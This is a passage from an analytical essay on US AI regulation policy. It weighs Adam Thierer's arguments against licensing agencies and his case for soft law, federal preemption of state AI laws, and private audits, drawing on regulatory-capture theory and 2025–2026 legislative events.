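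Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small firms. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It isn't a licensing law, but a licensing law could use the same threshold. The $20 million company would then pay nothing, and the smallest company covered would pay about 2 per cent of its revenue. Altman's phrase "above a certain scale" also suggests an exemption, although he was referring to capabilities, not revenue.

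Americans for Prosperity objects that a threshold discourages small companies from growing past it. A company with revenues of $499 million that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar would owe $10 million once it crossed the threshold, so it would need about $50 million in new sales to break even. That could make a company hesitate for a year or so, but it would hardly stop one that expected to reach $5 billion.

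Other problems with a revenue threshold are more serious. A company with $600 million in revenue and one new model could suffer badly while it waited for approval, whereas a much larger company could rely on sales of its existing products. Small firms that build on another developer's open model would lose access to it if the licensing rules kept that developer from publishing it, even though the small firms were exempt themselves. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory with rich investors and nothing yet to sell could train a very capable model without needing a license. Lawmakers could use computing power as the threshold instead, but the rules would then cover some of the small firms they had meant to exempt. A revenue threshold is still a good answer to the claim that licensing must crush start-ups, but it does much less to protect competition among the large developers.

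### Finding the unlicensed

In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer also warned that stopping developers from training frontier systems without permission would require "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. Training a model takes a large number of chips, so a regulator would have to know who had them and what they were doing with them. Thierer doubted that China would follow the same rules.

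How intrusive this would be depends on the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which the AI Now Institute describes as just above the largest model then active. Only a few companies could afford a training run of that size, and a regulator could keep track of them through data centres and cloud providers. This would be more like inspecting power stations than mass surveillance. But if better methods let a developer get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing, the regulator would have to let dangerous models through or lower the threshold tenfold, and each reduction would put more people under observation.

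Models that are already public present a harder problem, and Tom Wheeler, who supports regulation, agrees with Thierer on this point. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to locate illegal stations, one of which turned out to be a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Pirate stations can be traced by their broadcasts, but someone running a downloaded model at home emits no such signal. A licensing system that tried to control every capable copy would therefore need the kind of surveillance Thierer describes, though one limited to the largest training runs would not.

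### Advocates and politicians

Chilson and Thierer argue that the leading AI companies would likely benefit from regulatory capture. A 2026 R Street Institute essay uses economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain the role of safety advocates. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In the essay's account, safety advocates make the moral case for AI rules and large developers profit from them. Neither group has to be insincere or coordinate with the other. In Reason, two writers applied the same theory to Altman's proposal. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* criticizes the advocates more bluntly, accusing a faction of the effective altruism movement of lobbying for agencies with alarming powers.

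The theory explains why a self-interested request can attract sincere support. It is less useful for telling a bad rule from a good one, because a good safety rule would also have sincere advocates and would probably benefit some company. Anyone who claims that the bootleggers have won still has to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture.

Thierer's 2023 essay warned that compulsory audits could lead to political meddling with online speech. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up what was supposed to be voluntary government testing of frontier models. Lee (2026) reports that on 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. By the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime.

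Thierer told Politico, in remarks reprinted by the R Street Institute as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the vetting was "not voluntary at all". He objected to "politically unfavored actors" having to pull their models from the market late on a Friday to satisfy people in the administration. This is closer to the threats McChesney described, although there is no sign here of the payments that rent extraction involves. It isn't capture by industry, since the industry was the target.

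The episode supports Thierer's distrust of officials who can withhold permission, but it complicates his case against an agency because the government acquired that power without one. If an agency refused a company a licence under a statute, the company could at least ask a court whether the agency had applied the published standard. That review would offer less protection if the president could dismiss the agency's leaders for unwelcome decisions.

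### Heavy rules and weak ones

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft did not require a licence for outside evaluators who test models. The government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

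If Anthropic had wanted to keep out rivals, it should have asked for a demanding test that it could pass and newcomers couldn't. This draft would have left newcomers almost as free as Anthropic. It looks more like an attempt to get weak rules, which is the aim of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Even that isn't certain, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models four months earlier, giving it an obvious reason to want a judge involved. Circulating a draft is also lobbying, which may not succeed.

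A single company can also want both heavy and weak rules. In 2023 OpenAI proposed licences in Washington while lobbying the European Union not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk. The remedies differ. Exempting small firms, or requiring no licence at all, will protect competitors from heavy rules, but preventing weak rules requires officials with enough knowledge and independence to refuse what the industry offers them.

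R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* paraphrases Thierer as observing that AI incumbents often write their own regulation. The Anthropic draft fits that description almost literally, but Anthropic took it to Congress, so the absence of an agency would not have prevented it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shared Thierer's suspicion of incumbents a month before the leak but concluded that AI should be regulated. Noah thought Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, and wanted someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

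### The case for an agency

The economist Anton Korinek argued for a new regulator in a 2021 Brookings essay, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, drawing on internal Facebook documents that a former employee had leaked. Korinek distinguished getting an AI system to do what its owner wants from getting it to serve society, since an owner may profit from a system that harms other people. He expected both problems to become harder as systems became more capable. If he is right, a hospital regulator and a transport regulator will face the same underlying problem, and neither is likely to employ enough specialists to solve it. This answers Chilson and Thierer on expertise better than a list of new AI applications would.

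The AI Now Institute argues that many AI companies are now so large that penalties from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission amount to "little more than a budget line". The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied, and the institute thinks companies cooperate because of this control over sales. Thierer objects to the same power because it gives companies a reason to capture the agency. Both are probably right, since a large company would have little reason to try to capture a regulator that couldn't hurt it.

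The institute takes the danger of industry influence seriously. It cites an estimate that fees from drug companies paid for 65 per cent of the FDA's work in 2022. The agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An AI agency would probably also have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose products it would be testing. The institute concludes that lawmakers should expect industry influence and design the agency to resist it. Public funding and government-owned computers would remove two of these dependencies, but experts could still earn much more at the companies.

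Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, also want to redesign agencies rather than abandon them. They accept that powerful companies have far better access to regulators than ordinary citizens do. They warn that extra procedures, even those meant to include the public, can give the best-funded participants a further advantage. But they add that agencies also lose legitimacy when they fail to act on harms people are already suffering, a loss that Chilson and Thierer's comparison leaves out.

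Wheeler rejects licensing but still wants a new agency. He oversaw more than three million licences at the FCC and came to regard them as anti-competitive and a means of "incumbent enrichment", a view close to Thierer's. He proposes instead that every provider be required to meet standards for the effects of AI. His model is the FCC's rule for devices that give off radio signals. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet a limit on interference, but the commission didn't tell the manufacturer how to build it.

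This would remove the most valuable thing an agency can give away, the exclusive right to be in business, and with it Thierer's best argument, but his other arguments would remain. Radio interference is easy to measure, while people disagree about what counts as a harmful effect of a chatbot. Wheeler would have government, industry and civil society develop the standards together, and the largest developers could send the most engineers and lawyers to the meetings. His safeguard is that the agency would have to approve the standards and could enforce them, but this would work only if its staff could recognise a standard that the companies had written to suit themselves.

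## What Thierer proposes instead, from voluntary standards to overriding state laws

In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) explained how he would govern AI without a new agency. R Street published the paper as Study 283 in April 2023, a month before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system. Thierer would rely mainly on soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidance that aren't legally binding. Existing regulators and the courts would deal with any harms that soft law didn't prevent. He thinks formal rules can't keep up with the technology, which he calls the "pacing problem", and doubts that a divided Congress would pass them anyway. He allows that some advance restrictions "may eventually become more necessary", but wants to try the existing tools first.

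### How the tools would handle a faulty scanning program

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that looks for tumours in chest scans. The program works well on new scanners, but the company never tested it on an older model, where it misses one tumour in five.

Thierer starts with soft law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes standards but has no power to punish, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Developers who follow it work out where people will use a system, measure how well it performs there and fix the problems they find. A company that did this carefully would probably have tried the older scanner.

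A hospital could also insist on an outside audit before buying. Thierer expects AI auditing to become a profession, much as internal auditing did, with its own standards, examinations and certificates. He wants companies to choose audits for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, and he opposes inflexible legal mandates. An audit would help here only if the auditor asked which scanners the hospital owned.

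Once doctors noticed the missed tumours, the FDA could have the program recalled. If the company had advertised that it worked on any scanner, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also act against the company for deceiving customers. A patient could sue for negligence or failure to warn, and the hospital could sue for breach of warranty. Insurers would then charge similar companies more, or ask for better testing. Thierer worries that Americans sue so readily that liability may become too heavy.

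These tools reinforce each other. A jury might want to know why a company ignored NIST's framework, so a voluntary standard can have legal consequences even for a firm that never adopted it.

But a medical device is an easy case for existing law. The FDA reviews many diagnostic programs before anyone can sell them, so part of the patient's protection comes from prior approval, which Thierer opposes as a general rule for AI. A general-purpose chatbot that misread the same scan might have had no such review.

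### The driverless car

Thierer's main example of soft law in practice is the driverless car. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration considered requiring its approval before anyone could sell one. It suggested aircraft certification as a model, but acknowledged that this typically takes three to five years. Certifying the Boeing 787 had taken eight years and 200,000 hours of government staff time. Thierer argued that similar delays for driverless cars would lead to more deaths, because human drivers kill so many people.

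The Transportation Department dropped the idea. It issued guidance with version numbers, like software, and used "should consider" instead of "shall". The safety agency kept its power over recalls, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled about 362,000 cars to correct their self-driving software, a fix it could make over the internet.

The delay is a better argument than the staff time, since 200,000 hours over eight years is the work of about a dozen full-time employees. Thierer's driverless-car example describes voluntary federal guidance, but California has required permits for testing the cars on public roads since 2014, and companies kept developing them there. Whether or not the permits made the cars safer, the industry grew under both federal guidance and state licensing, so it is hard to credit the guidance alone for that growth.

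### From Biden's order to the states

Thierer's testimony to Congress shows that his main target changed. On 21 March 2024 he told a House Oversight subcommittee that President Biden's executive order on AI went beyond what Congress had authorised. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, and Thierer said Biden had turned it into a way of curtailing some kinds of innovation. He also asked Congress to override conflicting state laws, but this was one of several requests.

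Less than three months later, Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, asked the Joint Economic Committee for a "learning period moratorium". Congress would put off "new AI-specific bureaucracies, licensing systems, or liability schemes" and override burdensome state laws. Meanwhile, existing federal departments would review their own rules for gaps as well as excesses. The moratorium would constrain Congress less than the states, because a later Congress could repeal it and the states could not.

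Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Thierer turned his attention to the states. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer 2025) presented his case to a House working group that April. In May, *Adam Thierer Testimony* told a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that two forces were putting pressure on American developers. The "Brussels Effect" is the tendency of companies to follow European rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. He used "Sacramento Effect" to mean the burden of excessive state and local rules, with California the obvious leader.

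Thierer asked the members to imagine someone in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and requirements. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. That figure overstates the burden, since most bills never become law and some would have imposed few duties on developers. But a small company may have to keep track of many of them before it knows which will pass.

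The Senate had already rejected a moratorium when Thierer (2025) addressed a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He now offered preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, as an alternative, and was more exact about its limits. States would lose the power to regulate frontier developers and their models. They could not demand audits or impact assessments in advance to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though they could still punish discrimination after it happened. They would keep their general consumer protection laws and their say over AI in policing, schools and elections.

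Although Thierer opposed a new federal AI agency, he wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee the safety of frontier models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. He was also willing to consider "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements.

### The precedents for a learning period

Thierer's model for the moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. A state could tax a book sold online the same way it taxed one sold in a shop, but it could not add a special tax on online sales. The law also barred new taxes on internet access.

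This precedent for a temporary pause began as a three-year ban on internet taxes, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. The ban also covered a narrower subject. It deprived states of some revenue, whereas blocking state AI regulation may leave a state unable to protect its residents from a harm that Congress has ignored.

His other precedent, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, is closer to AI because it concerned safety. It kept the Federal Aviation Administration from writing most rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft while the industry was young. The agency could still act after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous incident, and it continued to license launches to protect people on the ground. Companies had to tell passengers the risks and get their consent. A similar AI law would let willing users try experimental products but still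 require a licence for activities that endanger other people, which is nearly the opposite of exempting frontier models from state safety law.

### What happened to the moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into H.R. 1, their large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", according to the text quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supported the moratorium. The ban would thus have covered existing laws as well as new ones. Frazier and Thierer (2025) answered common questions about the provision in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

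The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene then said that she had voted for it without knowing about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the whole bill. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) described the provision as "buried" and argued for letting the states regulate AI first.

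In the Senate, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The advocacy group ATR backed this version and, like Thierer, cited the internet tax law. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year pause with more exceptions, which Thierer welcomed on 30 June. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

A simple version of Olson's theory does not easily explain this result, because a few rich companies had much to gain and the public had little reason to organise. But the 40 state attorneys general who had objected to the House provision were also a small, organised group, and they stood to lose authority. In James Q. Wilson's scheme, this was interest-group politics rather than client politics.

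Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill. LawAI thought the attempt unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill without a moratorium. In December Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains that the order also directed officials to prepare recommendations for Congress, since a president can't repeal state laws. According to DC Journal, the planned legislation would spare some kinds of state law, including those on child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

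In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override undue state burdens and create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. In R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, Thierer called this a sensible basis for governance and stressed that many state laws would probably survive. He contrasted the framework with a 291-page bill from Blackburn, which he said "flirts with the idea of nationalization" of AI laboratories. The Foundation for American Innovation also liked the framework but noted that it lacked transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier companies, although California and New York had already enacted such rules. Thierer had been open to federal transparency rules six months earlier.

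On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in a 269-page discussion draft that combined preemption with new federal duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the draft as a request for comment before formal introduction. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A separate bipartisan bill drawn from the draft was introduced in the House in July. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan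 AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers. Thierer predicted on the R Street Institute site that states would keep adding to the patchwork of state laws, with new rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but Trump could veto it, and Londono thought this might push both sides towards a lighter law.

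### Lobbying without a new agency

Public choice theory also applies to Thierer's alternatives. He praises the highway safety agency's recall power, but the agency deals almost entirely with the car industry, and he and Chilson thought regulators focused on one industry were the most prone to capture. CAISI would be in much the same position if Congress gave it authority over frontier models.

Thierer also justified that role by saying state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information available in Washington. This is close to Korinek's argument for a specialist regulator. Thierer can fairly reply that a body that only writes standards has fewer favours to grant than one that issues licences, but this reply becomes weaker with each power Congress adds.

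Soft law such as voluntary guidance often escapes court challenges and White House cost-benefit reviews, two of Moss and Carpenter's safeguards against capture. A company that shaped a standard to suit itself might therefore face less scrutiny than if it had shaped a regulation. A captured standard does less damage than a captured regulation because rivals can legally ignore it. But if courts and insurers start to treat the standard as the test of reasonable care, rivals will have to follow it anyway.

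Preemption raises the largest problem. Public choice economists have often favoured competition between governments, because people and businesses can leave a badly governed state. A single federal law removes that check and gives lobbyists only one legislature to persuade. If fighting AI bills costs an industry $2 million in each of 50 states, it could spend the same $100 million on Congress alone. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak federal standard written by the industry would block stricter state laws, just as a moratorium would.

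Thierer answers that competition between states fails when California or New York can set the rule for everyone. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so Texans may have to live with a law they had no vote on. This is a good argument for overriding state rules on how companies build models. It is weaker for rules on how people use them, which a state can more easily confine to its own territory, and Thierer himself draws roughly this distinction. The argument also doesn't justify overriding state rules without replacing them. Replacing California's safety rules with federal ones would end the patchwork. Simply overriding them would end it too, but would also give developers the weaker regulation that Carpenter and Moss associate with corrosive capture.

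### Harms that come too late for a recall

Court cases and recalls mostly come after someone has been harmed. That works tolerably well for the scanning program, because doctors would notice the missed tumours, the company could withdraw the program and a court could make the company pay. In a rare catastrophe, all three conditions might fail.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability deters too little when a company can't pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, and a self-interested owner would spend no more than that on prevention. Insurance wouldn't solve this problem, because the company has little reason to insure against losses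 it could never pay.

Recalls have a similar limit. Thierer cites a 2022 poll in which 80 per cent of consumers fully complied with recall notices. That rate would remove most of the danger from a faulty toaster, but if a downloadable model could help someone make a biological weapon, one remaining copy might be enough for them to do it.

The federal framework that Thierer welcomed in March 2026 could weaken the courts further. According to Reason (2026), it called for Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. There are good reasons not to blame a toolmaker for every crime committed with a tool. But deliberate misuse is one of the main ways an AI catastrophe might happen, and Thierer's case against advance approval depends on legal action being possible after harm occurs.

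He dealt with such dangers in R Street's Study 291, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, in June 2023. It recommended continuous communication among countries, developers and professional bodies, with international agreements on some malicious uses. He thought a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He also thought pauses would be futile because countries would not give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing, and that the United States should therefore make sure it had them too.

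This is a serious objection to a worldwide ban. It is a weaker objection to a rule requiring American developers to test their most capable models before release, because that rule doesn't depend on China's agreement and needn't stop the research. The longer the tests took, the more of its lead the United States might lose. Thierer's later proposal for CAISI comes closer to addressing the problem, if CAISI could act on a model that failed its tests.

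### The White House Accord and the Illinois audits

Two measures in 2026 used private auditors instead of a licensing agency. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

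Much of this resembles Study 283. The commitments are national and voluntary, private auditors check them, and no company needs a licence. The main difference is that Thierer imagined NIST officials bringing many interested groups together, whereas the Accord is a bargain between a president and six very large firms. Three months before, the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records that Thierer and Chilson objected to that escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy". A company that remembered the withdrawal might not feel free to refuse a voluntary commitment. The standards could also favour the signatories if customers came to expect every developer to meet them.

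According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Thierer also prefers private auditors, but he wants audits to be voluntary and the regulation of frontier developers left to Washington. Public choice theory also suggests that audit firms may lobby for longer and more expensive audits, since developers will be legally required to hire them.

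Auditors under the Accord have the opposite incentive, to be lenient, because a company that hires an auditor voluntarily can replace one who finds too much. The Illinois law doesn't remove this problem if developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it stops them from dropping audits altogether. If Congress overrode the Illinois law and left only the Accord, no statute would prevent companies from dropping audits.
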